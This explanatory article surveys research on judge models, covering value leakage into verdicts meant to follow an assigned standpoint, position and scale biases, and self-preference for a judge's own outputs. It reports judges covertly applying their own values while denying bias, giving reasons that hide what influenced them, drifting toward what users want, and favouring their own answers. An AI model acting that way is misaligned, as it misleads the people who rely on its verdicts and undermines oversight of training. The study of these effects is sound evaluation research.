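# How a judge model's own trained values affect verdicts it is told to give from another standpoint

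## Judge models and the standpoints they are given

A judge model is a language model used to evaluate text. It receives instructions and the text to be judged, most often another model's answer to a question, and returns a score or picks the better of two answers. People use judge models mainly because human evaluation is slow and expensive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, agreed with human evaluators more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other.

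People often use a judge model to find out which answer a certain customer would prefer, how readers in another country would receive a text, or whether an essay meets a written standard, rather than to get the model's own opinion. The person, group or rule whose position the judge is told to take is called the assigned standpoint. But the preferences a judge model picked up in training can affect its verdict even when the instructions name a different standpoint.

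### Scoring and pairwise judging

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the procedure as a formula:

E ← P(x ⊕ C)

Here x is the material under evaluation, C is the surrounding context (chiefly the instructions), and ⊕ joins the two. P is the probability distribution from which the model generates its words, and E is the resulting evaluation. An assigned standpoint is part of C, and rewriting C does not change the preferences from training, which are part of P.

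In pairwise judging, the judge is given a question and two answers and names the better one. Some designs force a choice, some allow a tie, and some distinguish a tie between two good answers from a tie between two bad ones. In scoring, the judge rates one answer at a time on a scale, which runs from 1 to 10 in the default prompt of Zheng and colleagues. Scoring takes fewer judgments when there are many answers to rank, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of answers. Pairwise judging detects small differences that separate scores can miss, and its results vary less between judge models.

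In pairwise comparison, the order of the answers can change the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues showed judges two very similar answers and then swapped them, GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65 per cent of cases and Claude-v1 in only 24 per cent. So they ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won twice.

### Where the verdicts go

Some verdicts are used as benchmark results. In MT-bench, which the same team introduced, a strong model replaces a human panel in grading answers to 80 multi-turn questions in writing, maths, coding and other areas.

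Judge models' verdicts are also used to choose the data a model learns from. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, wanted examples on which people's tastes really differ. They had GPT-4o-mini rate whether a conversation left room for personal preference, then kept only the pairs of answers on which five judge models strongly disagreed. They started with 33,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two anonymous models. These filters, together with a minimum number of examples per user, left 1,338. The team divided the remaining pairs among training, validation and test users.

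Verdicts also serve as reward. In reinforcement learning, a reward model scores a model's answers, and training makes highly scored answers more likely. A conventional reward model outputs only a number, while a generative one first writes an evaluation, from which a program extracts the score. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a generative reward model built for individual users. From a user's past choices and any criteria the user has stated, it writes a description of what the user wants on this occasion, since the same person may want brief answers while driving and expressive ones in casual chat. It then writes weighted scoring criteria and scores each candidate answer. During training, another judge model gave each written evaluation a mark between 0 and 1 for how well it covered the user's criteria, and the reward combined that mark with a point for ranking the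 user's preferred answer higher.

A judge's leanings can therefore affect more than its own verdicts. A judge that favours gentle answers distorts the ranking in a benchmark. If its verdicts are used as reward to train another model, that model becomes gentler too, and it may later be used as a judge.

### How a judge comes to have preferences

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word over a very large body of text. The pretrained model can continue a document but makes a poor assistant, so post-training then turns it into an assistant with preferred behaviour. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes the two usual stages of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on instructions paired with good responses, which raises the probability it assigns to those responses. Preference optimization trains it on pairs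 of responses that people have ranked, which pushes it toward the chosen response and away from the rejected one.

Training can shape a model's values even when the training data doesn't mention values. Bhatia and colleagues saved copies of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models at intervals during post-training, asked each copy 550 questions on contested topics, and had GPT-4o classify every answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Most of the change in stance happened early in fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9 per cent of training steps. The same model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a synthetic set of task instructions, became more supportive of immigration and hardly moved toward neutrality. Preference optimization on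 a standard dataset then changed little, because the chosen and rejected responses in such data tend to express the same values. It could shift the model's stance when the dataset was built so that the two responses expressed different values.

Those figures describe what fairly small models write, which is not quite the same as how they judge. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) bears on judging more directly. It traces systematic value differences between reward models to their pretrained base models. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models using the same source and quantity of data. A judge's preferences therefore don't come only from post-training.

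A judge model's default priorities are the weights its verdicts show when nobody assigns it a standpoint, wherever those weights come from. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured something close to these priorities using a "Base Judge", a model that compares two answers with no information about any person. They compared its verdicts with those of individual human annotators, who could prefer either answer or stay neutral. When judging which answer was more harmless, Claude 3.5 Sonnet as Base Judge matched one annotator in 63 per cent of cases and another in 18 per cent. Some of that gap may come from how often each annotator chose neutral rather than from values, but the same default verdicts still suit some people much better than others.

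### Four instructions for one pair of answers

Suppose a user asks an assistant for comments on a weak business plan. Response A is short and bluntly says that the plan loses money on every sale and that the user should change the price or drop the idea. Response B is gentle and full of caveats. It praises the idea, mentions pricing as one of several things to look at, and suggests talking to an accountant. A judge has to pick one, and the instruction determines the question it must answer in doing so.

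The simplest instruction is to choose the better answer by the judge's own standards. The default pairwise prompt of Zheng and colleagues comes close to this. They ask the judge to be impartial and list factors to consider (helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail), but they don't weight them. They also tell the judge to ignore length. Level of detail probably favors B. Helpfulness could favor either answer, depending on whether a hard truth helps more when stated plainly or gently. The prompt doesn't settle that question, so the judge's default priorities decide it. This isn't improper, since nobody assigned the judge a standpoint.

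The weights given to different qualities can change the verdict, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the judge rates answer A at 9 out of 10 for candour and 3 for tact, and answer B at 4 for candour and 9 for tact. If candour counts for 0.7 of the total and tact for 0.3, A wins by 7.2 to 5.5. If the weights are swapped, B wins by 7.5 to 4.8, although the judge's marks are the same.

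A rubric, which is a written standard for evaluation, takes some of these decisions away from the judge. A rubric for the business plan might be "Prefer the response that states the most serious flaw first, and disregard tone." Response A does that, so the judge has to pick A even if its default priorities favour B. A rubric that favours the more "constructive" response leaves more to the judge, because the word could mean that the response tells the user what to fix or that it leaves the user willing to carry on. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) argue in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that language models can settle on a single reading of such open words, and that a model may replace the user's criteria with its own while the result looks neutral. A judge given a loosely worded rubric can therefore end up relying partly on its own standards.

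A predictive instruction asks the judge to forecast somebody's choice rather than decide which answer is better. Ryan and colleagues give their judge a description of the user and tell it to "decide which completion the user is more likely to prefer" (a completion is a model's response). They define the correct verdict as the answer with the higher R<sub>u</sub>, where R<sub>u</sub> is an unknown function that gives the worth of any answer to user u. If the person who wrote the business plan has picked terse criticism over encouragement in ten earlier comparisons, the verdict should very likely be A, even if the judge would itself have chosen B and even if B would do that person more good. The prompt used by He and colleagues explicitly tells the model to follow the pattern in the person's past judgments and to leave its own preferences out.

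A judge predicting a user's preference may have little evidence about that user. One prompt that Ryan and colleagues tested, taken from earlier work by Dong, Hu and Collier, supplies the user's age, gender, employment, education, marital status, religion, and countries of birth and residence. Little of this helps predict whether someone wants blunt feedback on a business plan. The judge can report low certainty when the profile is uninformative, but it still has to choose A or B. Their default set-up gives the judge no information about the user, and they invite it to speculate about the user's tastes before it chooses. In either case, the model itself has to fill in what is missing.

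The remaining instruction is to answer as if one were the person. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) distinguishes prompts that have the model respond as someone, such as "You are a Hispanic woman", from prompts that have it respond about someone, such as "Think of a Hispanic woman". A judge prompt in *PersonalizedRouter* (2025) is of the first kind. It gives the judge a user profile and tells it to select the answer "that you are most satisfied with". In the business plan example, "you" means the plan's author, so the judge has to react to A and B as that person would, whether thick-skinned or easily hurt. Without the profile, nearly the same wording would tell the judge to use its own standards.

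Asking a model to predict a person's choice and asking it to choose as that person can produce different verdicts, though in principle the verdicts should be the same. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, illustrate the principle with the question of whether a 20-year-old woman in the United States is old enough to drive, which has one answer however it is put. On questions of value, they found that the two framings gave different results, with forecasts closer to real survey answers than role-play in three of the four models they tested. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, had eight models judge whether an argument had changed a forum user's mind. All eight leaned further toward "no" as onlookers than when they played the user.

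Wedgwood and colleagues also tried a weaker cue, stating only which country the user comes from. This gives the judge information about the user but no standpoint to judge from. Likewise, a judge told that the business plan's author is a first-time founder has no instruction on whether to judge as the founder would, for the founder's good, or by its own standards.

Since the four instructions can call for different winners, a researcher can hold A and B fixed, change only the instruction, and check whether the verdict changes as the new standpoint requires. Suppose a judge picks B when asked for its own view. If it then has to predict the choice of an author who has always preferred blunt criticism, it should switch to A. If it stays with B, the cause may be leakage, the influence of its own trained values on a verdict that should rest on the author's, though it may also have misread the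 author. If the author likes reassurance, the judge is right to stay with B. A switch alone doesn't show that the judge has represented the new standpoint accurately. When Wedgwood and colleagues named a country in the prompt, the models' answers often moved a good deal, but not always toward the answers that people in that country had given.

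## What counts as leakage, and how to measure it

If a judge wrongly stays with the gentle Response B, its trained values may be leaking into the verdict, or it may have misread the author. Telling the two apart requires a more precise definition of leakage.

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) defines value leakage as a model's values influencing its answer contrary to the user's explicit or implied preferences. The paper uses "values" to mean preferences that reflect some general principle, such as wanting good outcomes for the world or wanting the company that built the model to do well. A fondness for the digit 7 would not count.

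For a judge model, the user's relevant preference is usually easy to identify, because the user has named a standpoint and wants a verdict from it. Implied preferences are harder to identify. For example, someone who asks which of two adverts their customers would like may not mention humour, but presumably wants the model to judge it by the customers' taste rather than its own.

### Detecting an influence on the answer

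Betley and colleagues vary a detail of the prompt that should not change the correct answer but would matter to a model with certain values, since nobody can remove a model's values and ask it the same question again. In one task, the user wants an accurate estimate of some quantity and mentions a bet with a friend in which money goes to a good cause if the estimate is above a threshold. In a second, otherwise identical prompt, the money goes to the cause if the estimate is below the threshold. The researchers sample many answers to each prompt and compare the two distributions.

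They need many answers because a single one proves nothing: a high estimate might be an honest one. They can, however, work out what share of the answers must have been biased to produce the difference between the distributions:

p<sub>biased</sub> = (p<sub>intervention</sub> − p<sub>baseline</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>baseline</sub>)

Here p<sub>baseline</sub> is the share of answers that match the model's values under the neutral prompt, and p<sub>intervention</sub> is the same share when the prompt contains the biasing detail. The formula assumes that every biased answer matches the model's values, and that unbiased answers match them as often as under the neutral prompt. If the shares are 50 and 80 per cent, p<sub>biased</sub> is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. Of 100 answers, all 60 biased ones match the model's values, and so do half of the other 40, which makes 80.

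Leakage is covert if a user who took the model's statements at face value would believe that the answer was unbiased. To measure covertness, Betley and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the reasoning behind each answer (often only a summary of it) and sort it by whether the model admitted to a bias, mentioned a possible bias without settling whether it had any effect, didn't mention bias, or denied it. The researchers then assign the biased answers to the most candid classes first, which gives the minimum number of false denials. To continue the example, suppose that of the 80 answers that came out the favoured way, 20 admit to a bias, 15 mention one, 10 don't bring it up and 35 deny it. The first three classes hold only 45 of the 60 biased answers at most, so at least 15 of the denials were false.

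A model that falsely denies being biased isn't necessarily lying. Betley and colleagues think it may intend to be unbiased but be unable to introspect well enough to notice that it has failed.

The reasons that judge models give for their verdicts often don't show what influenced them. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six judge models choose between two texts and give a reason. They attached invented labels to the texts, such as the dates 1950 and 2025, and then swapped them. On creative writing, swapping the dates moved Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 percentage points, and its reasons never mentioned the dates. On factual answers, Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates in 57 per cent of its reasons, but the swap still moved its choices by 32 points. A preference for recent text may be a shortcut rather than a value, so these results are better evidence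 about whether judges disclose what influences them than about leakage.

The hardest part of the method is identifying which value affected the answers. Betley and colleagues either ask the model what it prefers or infer a value from how well that value explains the answers, and they warn that both approaches can identify the wrong value. A negative result is also ambiguous, because a model may give the same answers to both prompts either because it keeps its values out of them or because it has no preference between the outcomes. A model that acts on a value in one setting may also not act on it in another.

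Research on judges can avoid some of this difficulty. The verdicts a judge gives when it is assigned no standpoint show its default priorities on the pairs under study, so researchers don't have to ask it about its values in the abstract. But these verdicts still need interpreting. A judge without instructions might pick the gentle answer because training made it value gentleness, or because it predicts that most users do.

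### A simple model

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a judge compares responses A and B on several qualities. Let d list how much more of each quality A has than B. Let w<sub>s</sub> be the weights that the assigned standpoint puts on those qualities, and w<sub>0</sub> the judge's default priorities. The leakage λ runs from 0, where only the standpoint counts, to 1, where only the default priorities do. The verdict is the sign of

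((1 − λ)w<sub>s</sub> + λw<sub>0</sub>) · d

The dot means multiplying each weight by the matching difference and adding the results. A positive total favours A and a negative one favours B. Economists describe people's guesses about their future tastes with a similar mixture, in which the guess falls between their future tastes and their current ones.

In the business plan example, A is more direct by one unit and less cautious by one unit, so d = (+1, −1). The author gives directness a weight of 0.7 and caution 0.3. The judge's default priorities are 0.2 and 0.8. By the author's weights A wins with 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and by the default priorities it loses with 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The mixture gives

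0.4(1 − λ) − 0.6λ = 0.4 − λ

So the judge picks A when λ is below 0.4 and B when λ is above 0.4. With λ at 0.3, the verdict is still right, but A's margin has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.1. A researcher who looks only at the winner would miss this change, though it might show up in the judge's scores or stated confidence.

The value of λ at which the verdict flips depends on the pair. If A were two units more direct and nothing else changed, the total would be 1.1 − 1.5λ, and the verdict would flip only at about λ = 0.73. A judge with λ at 0.5 would get the first pair wrong and this one right. To find λ from the share of wrong verdicts, one also needs to know how far apart the answers were.

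Leakage cannot change the verdict on a pair when the same response wins under both the standpoint and the judge's default priorities. For example, if A is one unit more direct and one unit more cautious than B, it wins by 1 under the author's weights and by 1 under the judge's, so it wins under any mixture of the two.

The model also separates two parts of judging. Perception is seeing which response has more of a quality, and it determines d. Prioritization is deciding how much each quality counts, and it determines the weights. People and models can agree in perception but differ in prioritization. In one case from *JudgeProfile* (2026), both groups found the same answer warmer and the other more direct, but most of the models preferred the warm answer, while a narrow majority of the people preferred the direct one. Leakage is a fault of prioritization, but a fault of perception can lead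 to the same wrong verdict. If the judge sees A as only 0.3 units more direct, the author's own weights give 0.21 − 0.3 = −0.09, and B wins without any leakage.

### Other causes of the same mistake

The judge may have too little information about the author. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024) calls this persona sparsity and has the judge estimate its own certainty to help identify such cases. The problem is easy to confuse with leakage, because a judge without enough information has little to go on except its default priorities. One can test for this by showing the judge more of the author's past choices, or by stating that the author cares more about directness than about caution. If the mistake disappears, missing information was probably the cause. If the judge keeps choosing B with high certainty, leakage becomes more likely.

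Position bias, the order effect that Zheng and colleagues found, is easier to rule out, because a judge that leaks picks the gentle answer wherever it appears. The effect is large enough to obscure leakage in a study that shows each pair only once. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judge models compared chatbot answers containing advertising, in both orders. On average, 31 per cent of their verdicts were inconsistent between the two orders, and no judge scored below 24 per cent. Judges also vary widely in how strongly they favour one position. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 items from a set of summaries, and in 794 of them it chose whichever summary came second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no overall lean toward either position.

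*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order of the score options or criteria in a rubric can also bias a judge. If a judge gave directness extra weight because it came first in the list of criteria, the result would look like one of the judge's trained values. Rearranging the list and averaging the verdicts reveals the effect of order.

A model may also shift its answer toward what the user seems to want, which researchers call sycophancy. A user who mentions a donation to a good cause presumably hopes it will go through, so an estimate that favors the donation could reflect either the model's own morals or sycophancy. Betley and colleagues tested a version of the bet in which the estimate decided only whether the user or the friend picked the charity. Claude models still favored the user, but less than they had favored the good cause. Sycophancy may therefore explain part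 of the original effect, but probably not all of it.

Sycophancy can be easier to isolate in judges, because the person asking and the person whose standpoint the judge takes may be different people. A researcher can keep that standpoint fixed and vary only the answer the person asking seems to want. If the verdict changes to match, the judge is being sycophantic. If it leans toward B even when the person asking hints at A, sycophancy doesn't explain the lean.

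### When the numbers themselves matter

A judge model may favor certain scores regardless of the text. If a user asks it to score as a harsh critic and it keeps giving 4 out of 5, its own values might seem to be making it lenient when it just tends to write 4.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested for such habits by reversing rating scales while keeping the criteria the same. If 5 meant "excellent" in the original rubric, 1 meant "excellent" in the reversed one. They then converted the reversed scores back, on a five-point scale by subtracting them from 6. A judge that follows the descriptions and gives a text 4 on the original scale should give it 2 on the reversed scale, which converts to 4. A judge that writes 4 out of habit gives 4 on both scales, and its reversed score converts to 2.

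Some disagreement between the two scales is only noise, since a judge may score the same text differently on a second run even at the most deterministic setting. So the team also ran the original rubric twice. They call the agreement between those two runs A<sub>floor</sub>, and the agreement between the original scores and the converted ones A<sub>flip</sub>. The effect of reversing the scale is the difference:

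Δ = A<sub>floor</sub> − A<sub>flip</sub>

Renumbering a rubric changed verdicts even though its meaning stayed the same. Across the 35 combinations of seven judges and five benchmarks, Δ was positive in 34 and zero in one. It was larger than 0.02, the team's threshold for a practically important difference, in 30 combinations, and in 25 of those the 95 per cent confidence interval was also entirely above zero.

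When Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4 scored summaries, reversing the scale lowered Gemma's agreement with its own scores by 0.169 and GPT-5.4's by only 0.042, measured against a repeat run in which nothing changed. Gemma reproduced its scores 97.7 per cent of the time in the repeat run, and GPT-5.4 86.2 per cent. Without that baseline, the two would have looked about equally robust, with A<sub>flip</sub> at 0.808 and 0.819, because much of GPT-5.4's disagreement was noise that would have occurred anyway. Likewise, a verdict that changes with the standpoint is weak evidence of the standpoint's effect if it also changes when the same standpoint is repeated.

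Kim and colleagues found that averaging the scores from both directions improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of the 14 cases where they could check it against graded ratings, though it requires a second scoring pass. They audited only judges that score one answer at a time, so their audit doesn't show whether judges that choose directly between two answers have a similar problem.

### Why accuracy hides leakage

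An obvious measure of a judge that stands in for someone is target agreement, or how often its verdict matches that of the person or group it represents. Suppose the author and the judge's default priorities choose the same winner in 80 of 100 pairs. A judge that ignores the author completely then has a target agreement of 80 per cent. One that sides with the author in half of the other 20 pairs reaches 90 per cent. If a is the share of pairs on which the two agree, r is the judge's success rate on the rest, and the judge makes no other mistakes, then

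target agreement = a + (1 − a)r

A judge can be 90 per cent accurate overall and still fail half the time in the only cases where the standpoint makes a difference, which few readers would guess from the overall figure. Nor can the figure be compared between people, because the judge will appear to represent an author very well if their tastes happen to match.

Agreement with human labels can require even less judgment than that. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that models reading only the surface form of the answers reproduced 55 to 67 per cent of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4 per cent of the human votes in MT-bench. It also tested seven judges, which scored 0.945 for stability when edits changed only wording that should not affect the verdict, but only 0.319 for responsiveness when edits changed the property they were supposed to judge.

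### Testing on pairs where the two disagree

A leakage test should use only pairs where the judge's default winner differs from the winner under the assigned standpoint, since only these can reveal leakage. To find them, a researcher first runs the judge without a standpoint, showing each pair in both orders, and then keeps the pairs where the standpoint requires a different answer from the judge's default verdict. The required answer has to come from outside the judge, either from the person's actual choices or from a rule that leaves no doubt about the winner. The researcher then gives the judge the standpoint and counts how often it still picks the default winner.

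Default verdicts are partly noise, so the judge will have gotten some of the selected pairs wrong by chance. It would get many of those right on a new run even without a standpoint, and comparing with the original verdicts would wrongly attribute that improvement to the standpoint. The proper comparison is therefore with a new no-standpoint run on the selected pairs.

The standpoint should also be reversed in a further run, so that the author now prefers gentleness to bluntness and the default winner becomes the correct answer. For 20 pairs on which the blunt author and the default priorities disagree, different kinds of judge would produce roughly these numbers of correct verdicts, averaged over both orders:

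| What the judge does | Author prefers bluntness | Author prefers gentleness |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the standpoint | 20 | 20 |
| Keeps to its default priorities | 0 | 20 |
| Can't tell the answers apart and guesses | 10 | 10 |
| Always picks the answer shown first | 10 | 10 |
| Goes against its default whenever it gets a standpoint | 20 | 0 |

A judge with partial leakage might score 12 and 20. The gap between the columns shows the leakage, because guessing lowers both scores equally. The judge in the last row overcorrects, and it would look perfect without the reversal. A real person has no exact opposite, but a researcher can look for two people who made opposite choices on the same pairs.

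A judge that keeps its own priorities and one that didn't understand the standpoint look the same in the table, since both fall back on the default. Telling them apart takes an explicit instruction and a control task. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) used both, with 13 judge models marking user requests as safe or unsafe. Adding the team's ordinary definition of safety to the prompt changed the judges' accuracy by at most 0.02. As long as the definition matched what the judges had learned in training, accuracy couldn't show whether they were following it.

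So the team changed the definition of "safe". In one version, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. In another, even a neutral request for information on a sensitive topic was unsafe. On a set of requests in four languages, more than 15 per cent of the verdicts should have changed, but only about 5 per cent did.

For the control, the team defined only ball sports as unsafe. Most judges classified every sample correctly, so they could generally follow a strange definition. The exceptions were the Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya, which misclassified between 15 and 45 per cent of the requests that were truly harmful but unrelated to sport.

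The team also kept the two changed definitions but removed every reference to safety and replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with 1 and 2. This more than doubled the judges' steerability, which the team measured by how many verdicts changed with the definition, though the judges still changed fewer than they should have. The requests and categories were the same as before, so the judges' trained idea of safety explains the original failure better than a misreading of either would.

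Some of that resistance may be deliberate. Alloula and colleagues suggest that developers may have made specialised safety judges harder to redirect because a judge that gives up its notion of harm on request would be easy to misuse. Deliberate resistance is still leakage by Betley and colleagues' definition, because the user asked for one standard and the judge applied another.

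## Do judges favour their own outputs?

Judge models often evaluate their own text. A benchmark may rank the judge's answers along with other models' answers, and a model that revises its own drafts has to grade them first. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own output more than the output's quality warrants. It is hard to measure because a judge can choose its own answers for several reasons other than favouritism.

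### From suspicion to self-recognition

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues raised the suspicion that model judges favour their own outputs. They compared the win rates that model judges and people gave to the same models. GPT-4 gave itself a 10 per cent higher win rate than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25 per cent higher one. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. Because the data were limited and the differences small, the team couldn't determine whether the bias existed. A controlled test would have required rewriting an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, and they saw no easy way to do that.

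Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether judges favour their own text because they recognise it. They define self-recognition as the ability to tell one's own output from text by other models or by people. The term doesn't imply that a model has any notion of itself, and a model could prefer its own text without recognising it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles, and each then compared one of its own summaries with one from another source. When asked which summary was better, all three tended to prefer their own. When asked which one it had written, GPT-4 was right 73.5 per cent of the time, while Llama 2 could reliably tell its own summaries only from human ones.

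The team then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own text. After 500 examples, both were right more than 90 per cent of the time, and their self-preference had grown in proportion. To test whether any extra training would have this effect, the team also trained copies on unrelated tasks, such as picking the summary with more vowels. Among those copies, self-preference rose with self-recognition in the same proportion. Panickssery and colleagues treat this as evidence that recognition causes preference, but not as proof. A model might, for example, identify its own summaries by their length and also favour long summaries.

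The study had no human ratings of the summaries, so it couldn't check directly whether each model's own were better, but it did have an indirect argument. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summary a probability of 0.7 of being the better one, and GPT-3.5 gives its own 0.6 for the same pair. These add up to 1.3, and since only one summary can be better, at least one judge is overrating its own summary. The sums did come out above 1. Guessing can't explain this, because the probabilities from two judges that guess would add up to exactly 1. But the sum would also exceed 1 if each model writes the kind of summary it would rate highly anyway, even if neither recognises its own writing.

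### Why voting for oneself proves little

A judge that usually prefers its own answers may do so because they are better. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models answered 620 questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written them. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above 99.4 per cent of the competing ones, but this may not be favouritism, since the eight judges together also ranked Opus 5 first by a wide margin. Qwen 3.8 27B placed its own answer above only 18.8 per cent of the others, but it may still have overrated its answers, since the panel ranked them last.

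When questions have checkable answers, researchers can test whether a judge's preference for its own answers is justified. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions to measure how often judges chose their own answer when it was wrong. Stronger models favoured their own answers more, but much of that preference was justified because their answers were better.

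Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, put the correction into a formula:

Bias = SP − Acc

SP is the average probability that the judge gives to its own answer, and Acc is the share of comparisons in which its answer is actually better. Where an answer key exists, it determines which answer is better. For open-ended tasks, other models that have no answer in the comparison judge which is better.

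The difference can be split into two kinds of mistake:

Bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)

Illegitimate self-preference (ILSP) is the average probability that the judge gives to its own answer when that answer is worse. Legitimate self-preference (LSP) is the same average when its answer is better. Roytburg and colleagues call the first product unearned credit and the second unrecognized merit.

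Suppose a judge's own answer is the better one in 70 of 100 comparisons. The judge gives its answer an average probability of 0.9 in those 70 and 0.4 in the other 30. SP is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75, and the bias is only 0.75 − 0.7 = 0.05. The judge overrates its worse answers by 0.12 (0.3 × 0.4) and underrates its better ones by 0.07 (0.7 × 0.1), and these errors largely cancel out. A judge could therefore have no bias by this formula and still often vote for its own answer when it is the worse one, so Roytburg and colleagues concentrate on ILSP.

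### The evaluator quality baseline

A high ILSP still doesn't prove favouritism. The questions a model got wrong are mostly ones it finds hard, and a judge that can't solve a problem may not be able to tell a correct solution from a wrong one. If it guesses, it will vote for its own wrong answer half the time, which gives an ILSP of 50 per cent.

Roytburg and colleagues therefore added a control, which they call the evaluator quality baseline. They take a question on which the judge's own answer lost to some reference answer. They then remove the judge's answer and put in one by another model that also lost to the same reference answer. The question is just as hard as before, but the judge no longer has an answer of its own to favour. What counts as self-preference is the difference:

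excess = s(own worse answer) − s(another model's worse answer)

Here, s is the probability that the judge votes for the answer over the reference answer. If the judge in the example above has an s of 0.4 for its own worse answers and 0.35 for other models' worse answers, the excess is 0.05. Most of the 0.4 would then come from a tendency to vote for worse answers regardless of who wrote them.

The team applied this control to the set-ups of four earlier studies, with 16 models and 9 datasets. On average, evaluator uncertainty accounted for 89.6 per cent of the self-preference that the original method would have measured. About half of the results stopped being statistically significant. In 44 per cent of the experiments, the judge showed no bias or a bias against its own answers.

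Some cases of self-preference survived. When Gemma-2-9b judged answers to everyday instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark, its ILSP was 43.5 per cent and its excess 22.9 points. It gave other models' inferior answers a probability of about 21 per cent, about half what it gave its own. On MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions, 7 of 11 models kept a significant excess. Qwen2.5-72B's excess was 19.3 points out of an original 62. Roytburg and colleagues didn't expect this from a test with fixed answers. They suggest that post-training may have given models a preference for certain ways of persuading, which then shows up in their answers.

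In comparisons from the two collections of news articles that Panickssery and colleagues had used, GPT-4 did not favour itself, which seems to conflict with the earlier research. It gave its own inferior summaries a probability of 47 to 49 per cent, and other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 points more. GPT-5 had decided which summaries were inferior, so the reversal may partly reflect disagreement between the two models about what makes a good summary. The counts were also small, with 59 comparisons on one collection and 104 on the other.

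The method depends on the substitute answers being about as bad as the judge's own, but the baseline treats narrow and wide losses alike. Roytburg and colleagues tried stricter matching, using only substitutes with the same wrong answer, or only models of similar overall accuracy. The results agreed, though with more statistical noise. A substitute may also come from a model closely related to the judge. If the judge favours the style the two models share, that preference raises both probabilities and cancels out in the difference.

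### Judging without a writing style

In all of these experiments, a judge's own answer differs from its rivals in wording, length and layout as well as in authorship. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed the differences in wording. Ten models were given the same list of 200 one-sentence story constraints, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a feature of style, and each model picked the 20 it considered most useful for writing a single story. Each model did this 30 times, producing 300 selections. No model wrote any of the text that the judges would see, so a judge could recognise who made a selection only from the constraints it contained.

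The selections did carry such a signature. A simple classifier guessed which model had made each selection by looking at the five most similar selections. It was right 50.7 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent by chance, so the models' choices differed enough that a judge could favour its own.

The same ten models then judged all 300 selections without being told the source of each. They scored each from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence, tellability (whether there is a point worth telling) and dimensionality (whether the elements give each other meaning). On raw averages, Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models' selections, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rated its own 0.90 points lower. But nearly every judge gave Kimi's selections high scores, so Kimi may have rated them highly because they were good.

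Chae and colleagues therefore estimated how many points judges added for their own selections, after adjusting for each judge's strictness and how well each model chose. With all ten judges included, the bonus was 0.181 points. Two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, hardly distinguished between selections, and at least 81 per cent of their scores fell on two neighbouring numbers. Without these two judges, the bonus was 0.003 points.

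Because dropping two of the ten judges could look selective, the team also analysed all ten, letting the size of the bonus vary by judge. The average bonus was still 0.181, but it was no longer significant (95 per cent confidence interval −0.08 to 0.44). The bonus varied a lot between judges, with a standard deviation of 0.41. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a self-preference that all judges share, but weaker evidence about any particular judge, since some may favour their own selections while others mark them down.

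### What the words "your own" do

Panickssery and colleagues had already tried telling judges who wrote each summary. On one of their two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each preferred whichever summary was labelled as its own, even when the labels were wrong. On the other set, and with Llama 2, the labels made no clear difference. Real model names complicate such tests because they carry reputations. Chae and colleagues cite an experiment by Saraf and colleagues in which the label "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them. This made Claude seem to favour itself and Gemini seem to disparage itself, though both may only have been responding to the names.

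Chae and colleagues told the judge, without using names, that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". For each judge, they put together 40 pairs of selections, one by the judge and one by another model, that the judge had scored almost identically when it didn't know the source. The judge then scored every selection under both labels, so half of the labels were false.

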